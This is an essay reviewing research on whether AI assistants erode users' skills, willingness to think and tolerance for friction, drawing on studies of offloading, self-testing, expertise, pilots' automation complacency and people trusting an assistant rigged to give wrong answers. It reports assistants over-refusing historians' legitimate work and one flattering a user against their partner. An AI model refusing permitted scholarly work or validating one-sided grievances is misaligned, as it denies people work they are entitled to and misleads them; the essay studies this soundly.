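# Do AI assistants erode users' independent thinking and tolerance for friction?

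## What would it mean for an assistant to erode independent thinking?

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. More than a billion people already use some form of the technology, according to estimates in Chalkidis and Søgaard's *Brainrot* (2026). They use it to write essays, look things up and get advice on how to live. People used to do much of this work in their own heads, and teachers, doctors and psychologists have begun to ask what happens to abilities that people stop using. Some historians complain instead that assistants withhold or soften material that readers ought to face. Critics often conflate these two complaints, though they concern the opposite faults of giving too much help and giving too much protection.

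One charge against AI assistants is that they help too much. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) opens with a student who repeatedly asks a mentor to solve coding problems. At some point, a decent mentor notices that the student is learning to ask for solutions rather than to code, and talks to them about it. The paper argues that current assistants don't step in like this, but give a complete answer immediately every time and never refuse "unless for safety reasons".

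The charge of too much protection starts from that exception. In September 2023 Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova (2026), in *High-Risk Memories?*, put 74 questions about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine to three chatbots. Google's Bard, since replaced by Gemini, sometimes gave no answer because a safeguard (a rule that stops a model from answering certain kinds of request) blocked the reply. A year later the historian Lorna Waddington (2024), in *Navigating Academic Integrity in the Age of GenAI*, described making a poster for a conference on genocide studies. The AI system flagged the word "genocide" as inappropriate and suggested "G Studies". Another system stopped partway through digitising a German military document from 1939, though it handled Allied documents of the same period without trouble. Waddington and de Blacquiere-Clarkson (2025), in *The humanities must have a role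 in overseeing AI ‘censorship’*, identify the second system as Gemini Advanced. They accept that some restrictions are necessary but object to ill-informed ones.

An answer can also omit the difficult parts of a subject. Lee, Ehrenreich and colleagues' *AI and The Future of Holocaust Research & Memory* (2026), from a group at the University of California, Los Angeles, reports that language models often get the facts of well-documented events right, yet leave out important details, avoid politically charged words and steer accounts of atrocities towards hope and a moral lesson. A reader may not know that anything is missing from such an account, whereas a plain refusal makes the omission obvious.

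### Capacity, willingness and friction

"Eroding independent thinking" could mean reducing people's ability to do a task without the assistant, or their willingness to try and keep trying. A person can have one without the other. A good programmer who no longer bothers to find bugs by hand still has the ability, at least for a while, and a student who spends an hour on an equation beyond their reach has plenty of willingness. Liu and colleagues found both effects in randomised trials with 1,222 people in total. Those who had had about ten minutes of AI help did worse once the help stopped, and they gave up more often. Over a longer period, losing willingness could well reduce ability too, since people who stop trying also stop practising.

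Loss of capacity takes two forms, because a person can lose a skill or never gain it. *AI In Dental Education* takes its terms for these from a Perspective article in *Nature Medicine*. Deskilling is the erosion of competence that an experienced clinician already had. Never-skilling is a trainee's failure to build that competence because the AI did too much of the reasoning during training. The same article adds mis-skilling, in which a trainee picks up bad reasoning by accepting wrong outputs. Never-skilling looks more worrying than deskilling, if only because a deskilled doctor remembers what good work looks like and may be able to relearn it. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey of US health-care staff in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Their worry is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't measure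 how much skill has been lost.

Losing a skill also does not always make a person less free. Few people who own a calculator regret losing the ability to do long division. Epistemic dependence means believing something because of a source whose reasons one cannot check. Whether it makes a thinker less independent is a philosophical question, which the next section discusses.

The other half of the worry is about friction, the resistance a person meets while thinking or dealing with others, which can take the form of mental effort, disagreement or disturbing material. Too much help mainly removes effort, though an assistant that flatters its user also removes disagreement. Too much protection removes disturbing material and sometimes the contested parts of a subject. A refusal can add friction, as when an assistant withholds a homework answer, or reduce it, as when it declines to describe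 a massacre, so "should assistants refuse more?" is a poor question. In Waddington's case, a single intervention added friction by giving her extra work and would have reduced it by taking the disturbing word off the poster.

Tolerance for friction can mean working through a difficult task, such as an algebra problem, or listening to people one disagrees with, such as political opponents. These may be one trait, so that a person who stops doing the first also stops doing the second, but that would have to be shown. Until then, evidence that assistants reduce effort doesn't establish that they reduce tolerance for disagreement.

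### Offloading, and why difficulty can help

Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for handing mental work to something outside the head, such as a list, a search engine or an assistant. People have long done this, and it is mostly sensible. It becomes a problem when they later need to do that work themselves.

Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, used a copying task to test how offloading affects memory. Students at the University of Tübingen rebuilt arrangements of 12 pictures on a tablet. The screen showed either the model or the copy, never both, so a student could memorise several pictures at each look or offload by going back to check more often. For half of the 172 students, the model appeared only after a two-second wait. These students went back less often and relied more on memory. They did worse at copying, even with the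 waiting time subtracted, but better on a surprise memory test at the end.

Two follow-up experiments, each with another 172 participants, complicate the result. In the second experiment, students knew that a test was coming and could choose how much to offload, and those who offloaded more still tended to remember less. In the third, students were also told about the test but had to offload as much as possible, and they made up almost the whole loss. So offloading need not damage memory; it does so when people don't put the mental effort it saves into remembering the material. Someone who asks an assistant for a finished email is usually not trying to learn to write emails, so the surprise test is probably the closer match to that kind of use. The third experiment is more encouraging for students who do want to learn.

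The two-second wait is a small example of what psychologists call a desirable difficulty, an obstacle that slows performance during practice but improves later memory or skill. Bjork and Bjork (2023), in *Introducing Desirable Difficulties Into Practice and Instruction*, list several: varying the conditions of practice, mixing topics instead of finishing them one at a time, spreading out study sessions, and testing oneself instead of looking at the material again. The list is based on a distinction between performance, or how well someone does during practice, and learning, or what remains afterwards.

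Self-testing is the best-known case. Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, gave 180 undergraduates a short passage about either the sun or sea otters and divided them into three groups, each with four periods. One group read the passage in all four periods, another read it in three and then wrote down what they could remember, and the last read it in one and spent the other three writing from memory, with no feedback. Half of each group took a final test after five minutes and the other half after a week.

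| What the students did | Average number of readings | Recall after 5 minutes | Recall after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read in four periods | 14.2 | 83% | 40% |
| Read in three, recalled in one | 10.3 | 78% | 56% |
| Read in one, recalled in three | 3.4 | 71% | 61% |

Students who reread the passage remembered more of it after five minutes than students who tested themselves, but much less after a week. The rereaders were also the most confident. When asked how well they would remember the passage in a week, they averaged 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.0 for the students who had tested themselves three times. This is a good reason to discount users' reports that an assistant is helping them learn.

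Rereading does not always have an early advantage. In an experiment in *The Testing Effect and Far Transfer*, self-testing led to better scores than rereading both after five minutes (57% correct against 31%) and after a week (59% against 41%). The benefit of self-testing after a delay is the more reliable finding.

A student who reads an assistant's finished solution is in roughly the same position as someone rereading a passage, because the student sees the right material but never has to produce it. This is only an analogy. Roediger and Karpicke measured recall of short prose passages, without an assistant, so their result can't settle what happens to reasoning. It is even weaker evidence that people benefit from disagreement or from disturbing material, such as accounts of massacres, because the passages were on topics like sea otters.

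### What evidence would count

How well people perform with an assistant doesn't show how well they would do without it. A high score might come from someone who learned a great deal or someone who copied everything, and only a later test without the assistant can distinguish the two. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* uses the term "augmentation paradox" for the possibility that an AI system improves a doctor's work on the current case by taking over the thinking that keeps the doctor competent.

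The central design combines such a test with random assignment. Suppose a researcher tosses a coin for each of 200 students, so that about half practise algebra with an assistant and half without. In this invented example, the assistant group averages 78 points out of 100 during practice and the other group 60. A week later, everyone takes a new test with no assistant, and the assistant group averages 52 and the other group 58. A school that looked only at the practice scores would buy the assistant, even though it left students six points worse off on the later test than ordinary practice would have.

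Is six points a lot? That depends on how widely students differ anyway. The standard deviation measures this spread: it is roughly the typical distance between one student's score and the group average, and when scores follow a bell curve about two thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of the average. Cohen's d expresses the gap between two groups in these units:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation within the groups

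If the standard deviation in the example is 15 points on both tests, the assistant group's lead in practice is a d of 18 ÷ 15, or 1.2, and its deficit on the later test is a d of 6 ÷ 15, or 0.4. With bell-shaped scores, a d of 0.4 means that the average student who practised alone would beat about two thirds of the assistant group. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In Roediger and Karpicke's study, students tested a week later scored 61% after repeated testing and 40% after repeated reading, a d of 1.26.

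*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a real case of the invented pattern, a randomised experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Students with an unrestricted chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group during practice, but 17% lower on a later exam without it. A second tool, which guided students through problems instead of solving them, raised practice scores by 127% and did not lower exam scores. (These percentages compare one group's score with another's and are not effect sizes in standard deviation units, such as d.) So there may be no single answer to whether AI help erodes ability, and much depends on what the assistant gives the student.

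The coin toss matters in this design because, without it, people who use assistants a lot may have differed from everyone else before they ever used one. A survey of 666 people found that heavier users of AI tools scored lower on a self-assessment of critical-thinking behaviour. AI use might have caused the lower scores, but people who dislike critical thinking might also use AI more, or a third factor, such as a shortage of time, might cause both. The way people think could plausibly affect how much they use AI. *Get the unbalance right* summarises earlier research in which lower ability and lower confidence predicted more offloading, and *Offloading items from memory* reports that people who could hold less in short-term memory offloaded more when they had the choice. A larger survey would measure the correlation more precisely but would not show its cause.

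Even a randomised experiment has to be designed carefully. A blank answer looks the same whether the student couldn't solve the problem or wouldn't try, so researchers who want to separate capacity from willingness have to record skipped questions and time spent as well as marks. The timing of the test also matters, as the rereaders' sharp decline between five minutes and a week shows. The right comparison depends on which loss researchers are studying. To study never-skilling, they need a comparison group of learners who practised without the tool. For deskilling, they need people who already had the skill, along with either a measurement from before the tool arrived or a group of colleagues who kept working without it. Automation complacency, in which people monitor a system too little because it usually works, is a separate problem because it does harm while the tool is still in use.

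The evidence described so far for the charge that assistants protect users too much lacks most of these elements. Waddington's cases and Makhortykh and colleagues' audit cover what the systems produced, but not how the refusals affected anyone's readiness to face hard history. A direct test would give some people an assistant that refuses or softens its answers and others one that answers plainly, then take both assistants away and compare how many people in each group choose to read a survivor's testimony and how many finish it.

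### An official concern with a thin record

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, has a section on "risks to human autonomy". It treats declining cognitive skills as one such risk and cites the 666-person survey. It also cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by about 6% three months after AI support was introduced. The survey shows a correlation, and the clinical study compares results before and after, so anything else that changed in those months could have contributed to the drop. Bengio and colleagues call the research "nascent" and ask for further studies. They note that researchers have little access to data on how people use chatbots and that few studies follow users over time.

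Technical AI researchers have rarely studied the subject. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found 10 on threats to cognition and mental health, none of them on deskilling. A keyword search will miss some papers, and psychologists and education researchers mostly publish elsewhere. The same search found far more papers on hate speech and harmful content, risks that protective defaults are meant to prevent.

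## Is relying on a tool or an expert a loss of independence?

Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have never looked at the evidence. Hardwig (1985) opens *Epistemic Dependence* with a list of personal beliefs of this kind, including one about an irregular heartbeat and another about a stalling car, and argues that holding them is usually not irrational. If Hardwig is right, critics of AI assistants need to show more than that people depend on them.

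### Hardwig's case for deference

In Hardwig's argument, person A has evidence for a claim, perhaps from years of cancer research. Person B has none, but has good reason to think that A has done the work needed to find out. Hardwig argues that B then has a good reason to believe the claim. It is an odd kind of reason because it isn't evidence for the claim itself, and the case for the claim gets no stronger when B learns about A. B's reason also depends on A's, because a chain of trust is sound only if someone at the end of it has the evidence.

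Often a layperson could not do the expert's work even with unlimited time. Hardwig, who struggled with first-year calculus, cannot read the work that supports the theory of relativity, let alone assess it. If that made his belief in the theory irrational, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society discovered more. Hardwig finds this paradoxical and concludes that the layperson is justified in believing the expert.

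This only permits deference, but Hardwig also argues that reason often requires it. Kant made "think for oneself" a basic rule for avoiding error, and Hardwig calls the ideal behind it romantic and unrealistic. A talented person could become independent of any one expert, but someone who tried to become independent of all of them would end up with crude and untested beliefs. On this view, a patient should not read up on an illness and then make their own diagnosis. The patient can raise objections but must let the doctor judge them, and may have to accept that an objection is bad even though it still seems convincing.

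Experts also rely on other experts. Hardwig describes a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors, for which about 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years just collecting the data. Many contributors to such a paper don't know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. Hardwig leaves readers to decide whether people can know things without having the evidence, or whether only the group as a whole knows them.

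By this standard, someone who asks an assistant what a clause in a contract means is doing nothing unusual. But B needs a good reason to trust A, and an assistant doesn't fit A's role well. Hardwig defines experts by their sustained inquiry into a subject, not by whether they are right. An assistant's answer may draw on other people's research, on a search it has just run, or on very little, and the user often can't tell which. The argument also applies only to claims for which there can be evidence. In a separate paper, Hardwig treats moral reasoning as a dialogue between equals.

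### Tools as parts of the mind

In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a tool can be part of a person's mind. If it is, relying on it is no more a loss of independence than relying on one's memory. Their argument starts from a parity principle, which *Extended active inference* quotes. The principle is roughly that a process outside the head counts as thinking if it would count as thinking inside the head.

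Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down in a notebook whatever he needs to remember. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is good, recalls the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers see no deep difference between the two cases, and conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook.

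Otto would do badly in a memory test without his notebook, but that would not show that the notebook had harmed him. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) proposes two measures that help researchers distinguish relying on a tool from losing an ability, both designed for tools that check whether claims are true. "Tool-removal cost" is the difference between people's current performance with the tool and without it. Nearly everyone has such a cost for long division without a calculator. The "epistemic transfer effect" is how much earlier use of the tool changes later performance without it, compared with spending the practice time some other way. Only this second measure bears on erosion, and even if tool users' ability has not declined, they can still score below people who kept practising.

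Is an assistant like Otto's notebook? Otto always has the notebook with him, consults it easily and trusts it automatically. He also wrote the entries himself. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) objects that users should not trust a language model automatically, because models have tended to express high confidence whether or not they were right. It concludes that a well-used model is "consulted, not extended". Better models would weaken this objection, but users would still not have seen or approved most of what an assistant produces before it appeared on the screen.

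A tool can do harm even if it is part of someone's mind. New Scientist describes a 2019 experiment at the University of Waterloo in which volunteers typed out a list of words to help them remember it. When the researchers secretly added a word to the typed list, the volunteers were highly confident that it had been there all along. According to the same article, Clark considers extending the mind neither good nor bad in itself, but worries that doing so through online services leaves people vulnerable to power cuts and cyberattacks. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025) also start from extended cognition and still see a risk that AI will reduce students' mental activity. So one can accept Clark and Chalmers's view and still worry about how people will manage without the tool.

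### Plato's objection and the value of understanding

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story in which King Thamus makes a similar complaint about writing. The Egyptian god Theuth offers him the invention of letters as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that people who rely on writing will stop exercising their memories and, because they can read a great deal without a teacher, will seem to know things that they don't. Socrates himself adds that a written text is like a painting, which looks alive but can't answer questions.

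Socrates's complaint that writing can't answer questions doesn't fit AI assistants well, because they can. The king's point about seeming to know things is harder to dismiss, because believing something true is different from understanding it. Suppose an engineer tells a town council that a bridge can carry 20-tonne lorries. The councillors now have a true belief and a good reason for it. But the engineer also knows why it is true, and so can work out what would happen if the town added a tram line or the steel began to rust. The councillors would have to ask again.

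Hardwig accepts that this gap exists and gives a more extreme example, in which an eminent physicist tells someone who has no idea what a quark is that quarks are fundamental particles. Hardwig thinks we may have to say that the listener can know this without understanding it. Shevchenko's *On epistemic dependence* (2024) lists a possible gap between knowledge and understanding among the undesirable results of accepting epistemic dependence uncritically.

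How much the gap between knowing an answer and understanding it matters depends on what the person needs. A cancer patient needs to know that laetrile, a discredited remedy, doesn't work, but can manage without the biochemistry. A medical student needs the biochemistry too, because doctors meet cases that nobody has described in advance. Nyholm (2023) considers the possibility that AI, instead of extending people's minds, enables them to behave in "artificially intelligent ways", and discusses this as a possible form of cognitive enhancement. It also seems similar to Thamus's fear that writing would make people appear wise without being wise.

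An assistant can narrow the gap as well as widen it. Few people can ask a physicist to spend an evening explaining quarks, starting from school science and going back over whatever was unclear, but an assistant will do that for anyone who asks. This could make people less dependent than Hardwig's layperson, who often has to accept a conclusion and rely on others to understand the reasons for it. However, this only helps users who want the explanation, and getting just the answer is usually quicker.

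### How laypeople judge their sources

Hardwig argues that laypeople can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying or hiding a mistake, or is giving in to pressure from colleagues. They can also ask other experts whom to trust, although this only makes their dependence more careful and does not end it. When even the best experts disagree, laypeople should suspend judgement or admit that they are choosing on some other basis. Laypeople need these checks more than experts do, because a biased physicist's colleagues can test the physicist's arguments and find the errors, but a layperson can only consider who is speaking and why.

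Some of the checks work less well on an assistant. A doctor knows that reckless advice can cost them their licence and reputation, but an assistant has neither to lose. The company behind it can face lawsuits and bad publicity, but that is only indirect accountability for a wrong answer in a private conversation. The company also has commercial interests, and a user can't easily see whether they affected the assistant's answer.

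The lack of visible disagreement is probably a bigger problem. A patient who hears different opinions from two doctors learns that the question is open. Someone who asks one assistant gets one answer, and asking a second may add little if the two models were trained on much the same material. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, warn that large populations relying on similar systems could drift towards the same beliefs and the same ways of justifying them, without anyone having persuaded anyone else. An assistant can set out both sides of a dispute among experts, often better than either side would, but the user then depends on the assistant to describe it accurately.

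It can still be rational to trust an assistant. People trust thermometers because they have a good record, even though they don't face the licensing rules and peer criticism that human experts do. A user who has checked a year of an assistant's answers about tax, or has read a careful test of them, has the same kind of reason to trust it about tax. That record is not a reason to trust its answers about medicine or history, even if they are equally fluent.

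### Does belief offloading differ from deference?

Guingrich and colleagues think that assistants bring a danger beyond ordinary cognitive offloading, which they call belief offloading. The user hands over the work of forming, keeping or revising a belief. They set out three conditions:

1. The user comes to believe something because of what the assistant put forward, and does not merely look up a fact there.
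2. The user reasons from the belief or acts on it.
3. The belief lasts and goes on guiding the user in other situations.

The belief may then spread to related beliefs. In one of their examples, a user asks for help wording a message to a partner about the partner's behaviour. The assistant drafts the message, which is ordinary cognitive offloading, but it also validates the user's frustration and suggests that the partner was inconsiderate or immature. The user starts an argument, assuming that the partner shows no respect, and bases later decisions about the relationship on the same assumption.

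Ordinary deference can meet all three conditions. A patient believes that their blood pressure is too high because a doctor said so, starts taking pills, and is still taking them and avoiding salt 20 years later. Guingrich and colleagues reply that human testimony passes on a belief that someone already holds, whereas an AI system generates or frames a claim that the user would not have reached independently. But a doctor who makes a diagnosis also generates a claim that the patient would not have reached independently. Their general definition also covers reliance on other "agents, or institutions", which would include the doctor.

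They also distinguish offloading from delegation, in which the user has the assistant collect the arguments for and against a policy and then decides alone. The distinction is real, but it applies to any adviser. One of their examples of offloading is endorsing a claim mainly because an AI system endorsed it. Hardwig would recommend endorsing a claim for that reason if the adviser were a cardiologist.

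Belief offloading is therefore better understood as deference in conditions where it easily goes wrong, as in the example of the message to the partner. The user asked about wording and never decided to defer to anyone about the partner's character. The user also didn't consider whether the assistant could judge it well after hearing only one side of the story. Whether someone was inconsiderate is also partly a moral question, so it falls at least partly outside Hardwig's argument.

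The paper's other main example is less convincing. A newcomer to Cambridge asks an assistant for a grocery store and ends up at Waitrose, an upmarket chain. They keep shopping there and acquire a posh image, although the cheaper ALDI would have suited their own beliefs better. A neighbour could have given the same tip, with the same result.

An AI assistant can give the same advice to millions of people, which a neighbour could not. Guingrich and colleagues point out that most users of language models talk to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, so an update to one of these could move many people's beliefs in one direction. This seems the most distinctive part of their case, but they present no new data and treat the size and direction of any such effect as an open question.

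### What earlier tools did to their users

Sceptics reply that similar worries in the past turned out to be wrong. Margondai and colleagues remark that hardly anyone now thinks literacy diminished human thought, as Thamus expected it would. There is data on more recent tools, and the data on calculators is the most reassuring.

Hembree and Dessart's 1986 meta-analysis statistically combined the results of 79 classroom studies of calculators, and Ellington's 2003 meta-analysis combined 54. Margondai and colleagues report that in both, calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. Brookings, a think tank, was more cautious in 2016, writing that these two reviews and a third gave "qualified support" for calculators in teaching. It said the reviews generally found that calculators improve attitudes to mathematics and do not harm paper-and-pencil skills. The last finding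 matters most here because it concerns what students can do without a calculator.

In the studies Brookings describes, however, students with and without calculators followed the same mathematics curriculum. We can therefore infer little from the results about what would happen if a school handed out calculators and stopped teaching arithmetic. Average results can also obscure harm to some students. *Use of Calculators* (Cavanagh, 2008) describes a study of elementary-school pupils by Bethany Rittle-Johnson and Alexander Kmicikewycz. Calculators made no difference to the performance of pupils who already understood multiplication well, but had a negative effect on those who struggled with it. We would expect this result if the main danger is never-skilling, and it suggests that pupils are better off learning a skill before they use a tool for it.

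Search engines are the standard example of a tool that harms memory, but the evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. Sparrow, Liu and Wegner reported in 2011 that people remember information less well when they expect to be able to look it up later. This is known as the Google effect, and Guingrich and colleagues still describe it without reservation. Other researchers have repeatedly failed to reproduce parts of the original work, notably in the Social Sciences Replication Project of 2018, and Margondai and colleagues cite the 2011 study as history rather than evidence. The copying experiments from Tübingen better support the claim that offloading can reduce memory, though they also suggest that it doesn't have to.

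Satellite navigation gives more cause for concern. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), as summarised by Margondai and colleagues, found that habitual GPS users had worse spatial memory of the kind that depends on the hippocampus, a brain region involved in finding one's way. This could be because people with a poor sense of direction have more reason to use GPS. The habitual users' spatial memory also declined more steeply over three years, which makes that explanation less likely but does not rule it out, since people whose sense of direction is already getting worse may turn to GPS more.

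Evidence on ageing suggests the opposite. Benge and Scullin's 2025 meta-analysis of 57 studies, covering more than 400,000 older adults, found a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment among those who used technology more. Margondai and colleagues take this to favour "technological reserve", the idea that using technology helps protect the ageing mind, over "digital dementia". Cause and effect are uncertain here too, because people in early cognitive decline may stop using computers. Many of these older adults also learned to write, calculate and read maps long before they owned a smartphone, so studying them can't show what happens to someone who never learns. Cognitive impairment is also a broad outcome, and a person could lose the ability to construct an argument without being close to cognitively impaired.

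The record is strong evidence against the idea that each new tool makes people less intelligent in general, but it gives much less reassurance that people will keep or develop particular skills, especially if they have not yet learned them.

### Where the analogy with calculators fails

A calculator takes over only the arithmetic in a decision, while an AI assistant can also take over the framing, reasoning and judgement. Suppose a couple want to know whether to refinance their mortgage. If they use a calculator, they still have to decide which costs to compare, how long they expect to stay in the house and how much risk they can bear. If they ask an assistant "should we refinance?", it can choose the costs, make the assumptions, weigh the risks and recommend a decision, even though some of those judgements depend on what the couple want from life.

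Margondai and colleagues argue that generative AI might break with the pattern of earlier tools mainly because it can compose people's thoughts for them. Earlier tools took over storage and calculation but left the composing to people. An AI assistant also adapts to its user, unlike a calculator, and they cite earlier work by Hernández-Orallo and Vold that links this adaptability to a risk of manipulation. They call their argument a hypothesis with early and limited support. The closest precedent may be cockpit automation, which has left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to diagnose faults and decide what to do next.

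The analogy still holds for some uses. Someone who asks an assistant to convert a recipe to metric units or organize a bibliography is using it much like a calculator, and there is little reason to expect a different result. The couple could do the same by choosing the assumptions themselves and asking the assistant only to do the arithmetic.

Calculators and AI assistants differ most in the skills people need to check their answers. A person who can no longer do long division can still notice when a calculator's answer is ten times too large, because estimating is a different skill from long division. When an assistant has done the reasoning, the user has to reason about the problem to judge the answer, which is the skill the user has stopped practising.

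## Why do people accept an assistant's answers without checking them?

Engineers had met this problem by the early 1980s. Computers were taking over the control of chemical plants and power stations, and the people who had run them increasingly just watched. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that this left operators with two jobs, monitoring the computer and taking over when it failed, and made both very hard to do well.

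Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. After years of watching a screen, an expert may handle the controls like a beginner, and will have to take over just when the plant is behaving strangely. Operators who ran a plant by hand also kept a picture of its current state in their heads, and some came in up to half an hour early to form one. Someone who has only been watching lacks that picture when the alarm sounds.

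Monitoring is hard because so little happens. Vigilance experiments had found that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display that rarely changes for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And a company usually installs the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, so the operator is poorly placed to judge them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely practise. The first people to supervise automated plants had at least run them by hand, but their successors would not have. This is an earlier version of the worry about never-skilling.

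Pilots are the best-studied example. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours each, in a Boeing 747 simulator with various automatic systems on and off. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, though only two of them ever practised with all the automatic aids off. They had much more trouble with the thinking that flying requires. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one finished without a significant error.

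The equipment failures are more relevant to AI assistants. They show that people can notice a problem and still fail to check it properly. When the researchers secretly made an altimeter lag, every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but five didn't compare it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When the researchers blocked the airspeed sensors, 15 of the 16 pilots flew on until the stall warning went off.

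Pilots reported thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when the flight computer was navigating, and 5% of the time when they navigated themselves. Those whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots keep their skills only if they follow along with the computer. That is plausible, but the study had only 16 pilots and no record of how well they had navigated years earlier.

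Aviation regulators have responded mainly by encouraging pilots to practice flying manually. The European regulator recommended manual flying exercises in 2013, and in 2017 its American counterpart encouraged pilots to switch off the autopilot when it was safe (Leonidov, 2025, *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*). Casner and colleagues' results suggest that practice in navigating and in diagnosing faults is at least as urgent.

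### How much monitoring is enough?

Researchers distinguish automation complacency, as when a plant operator stops looking at a gauge, from automation bias, which is acting on a machine's advice instead of checking other evidence. A doctor who prescribes what the software recommends without reading the patient's notes shows automation bias.

Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed experiments on automation complacency and automation bias and attributed both largely to how people direct their attention. Complacency appears when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone doesn't eliminate it. Automation bias produces errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and errors of commission, in which they follow the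 machine's bad advice. Training and instructions don't reliably prevent either kind of error.

But a busy person can't watch everything, and it is sensible to ignore a machine that almost never fails. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made this objection in 2000. They argued that researchers can call an operator complacent only if the operator monitored less often than the best possible strategy required. If the best strategy is to check a gauge every ten minutes, an operator who follows it will sometimes miss a fault for nine minutes without having done anything wrong. They added, in a passage that Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes, that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

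*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* estimates the best monitoring strategy for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. Applied to data from earlier experiments, the model indicated that people whose automation was constantly and highly reliable fell short of that strategy. This is some evidence that complacency can be a real fault. To establish this, though, a researcher has to know a lot, including how much a glance takes away from the other tasks and how much harm a missed failure does.

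### When checking pays

The same reasoning applies to an assistant's answers. Let e be the chance that an answer is wrong, h the chance that checking would catch the error, L the cost of missing it, and c the cost of the check. Checking is worth the trouble when

e × h × L > c

The left side is the average loss that a check prevents. Suppose that a missed error takes ten minutes to fix, and that a check takes one minute and catches seven errors out of ten. If the assistant is wrong one time in five, a check saves 0.2 × 0.7 × 10 = 1.4 minutes on average, which is more than the minute it takes. If the assistant is wrong one time in 50, a check saves only 0.14 minutes on average, so the user saves time by skipping it. A check breaks even when the assistant is wrong one time in seven.

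Accepting an accurate assistant's answers without checking them can be reasonable rather than lazy. Suppose a user checks the answers from one assistant but not those from a more accurate one. Over 1,000 answers, the less accurate assistant makes 200 errors, and the user spends 1,000 minutes checking, catches 140 errors and misses 60. The more accurate assistant makes 20 errors. The user misses all of them, but that is still a third as many, and the user saves more than 16 hours.

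The best answer is that checking is also practice. The rule counts only what a check does for the current answer, not how it affects the user's ability to check later ones. Suppose that after a few years without checking, the user's chance of catching an error has fallen from 0.7 to 0.05. The user then asks about something important, where a mistake would waste 500 minutes. With the old skill, a check would have saved seven minutes on average, even with the better assistant. Now it would save half a minute, so under the rule the user again skips it. Each skipped check was reasonable at the time, but together they have left the user with little ability to catch an error when it matters.

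The drop in h in this example is extreme, and how fast h falls in real life has to be measured. It may not fall at all if the user practises the skill elsewhere, or if checking only means opening a link to a source. Assistants that show their sources and reasoning can also lower c. But the basic problem remains the one Bainbridge described, that the more reliable a system is, the less reason anyone has to stay good at catching its mistakes.

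Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. A user could similarly check one answer in 20, regardless of the rule. This takes little effort and provides some practice. But with the better assistant, the user would catch an error only about once in every 1,400 answers, and people are bad at spotting things that rarely appear.

The rule also depends on users knowing how often the assistant is wrong, but they usually have only a rough idea, based on their own experience and the assistant's reputation.

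### What happens when the assistant is secretly wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested what people do when an assistant is much less reliable than they have reason to expect. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total, including a small online repeat of the first. Participants tried to solve seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

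Participants with access to AI could consult a version of ChatGPT, shown next to each puzzle, as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random and about equally often. It added a short explanation either way.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult the assistant, which they did on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it, they followed it 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong.

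The third experiment tested whether incentives and feedback would make people more careful. Some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. This raised the rate at which they rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%. They also became slightly more likely to accept good advice, so they had not simply become more suspicious of all advice.

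| Share of puzzles solved | Without AI | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Experiment 3, no incentives or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Experiment 3, incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

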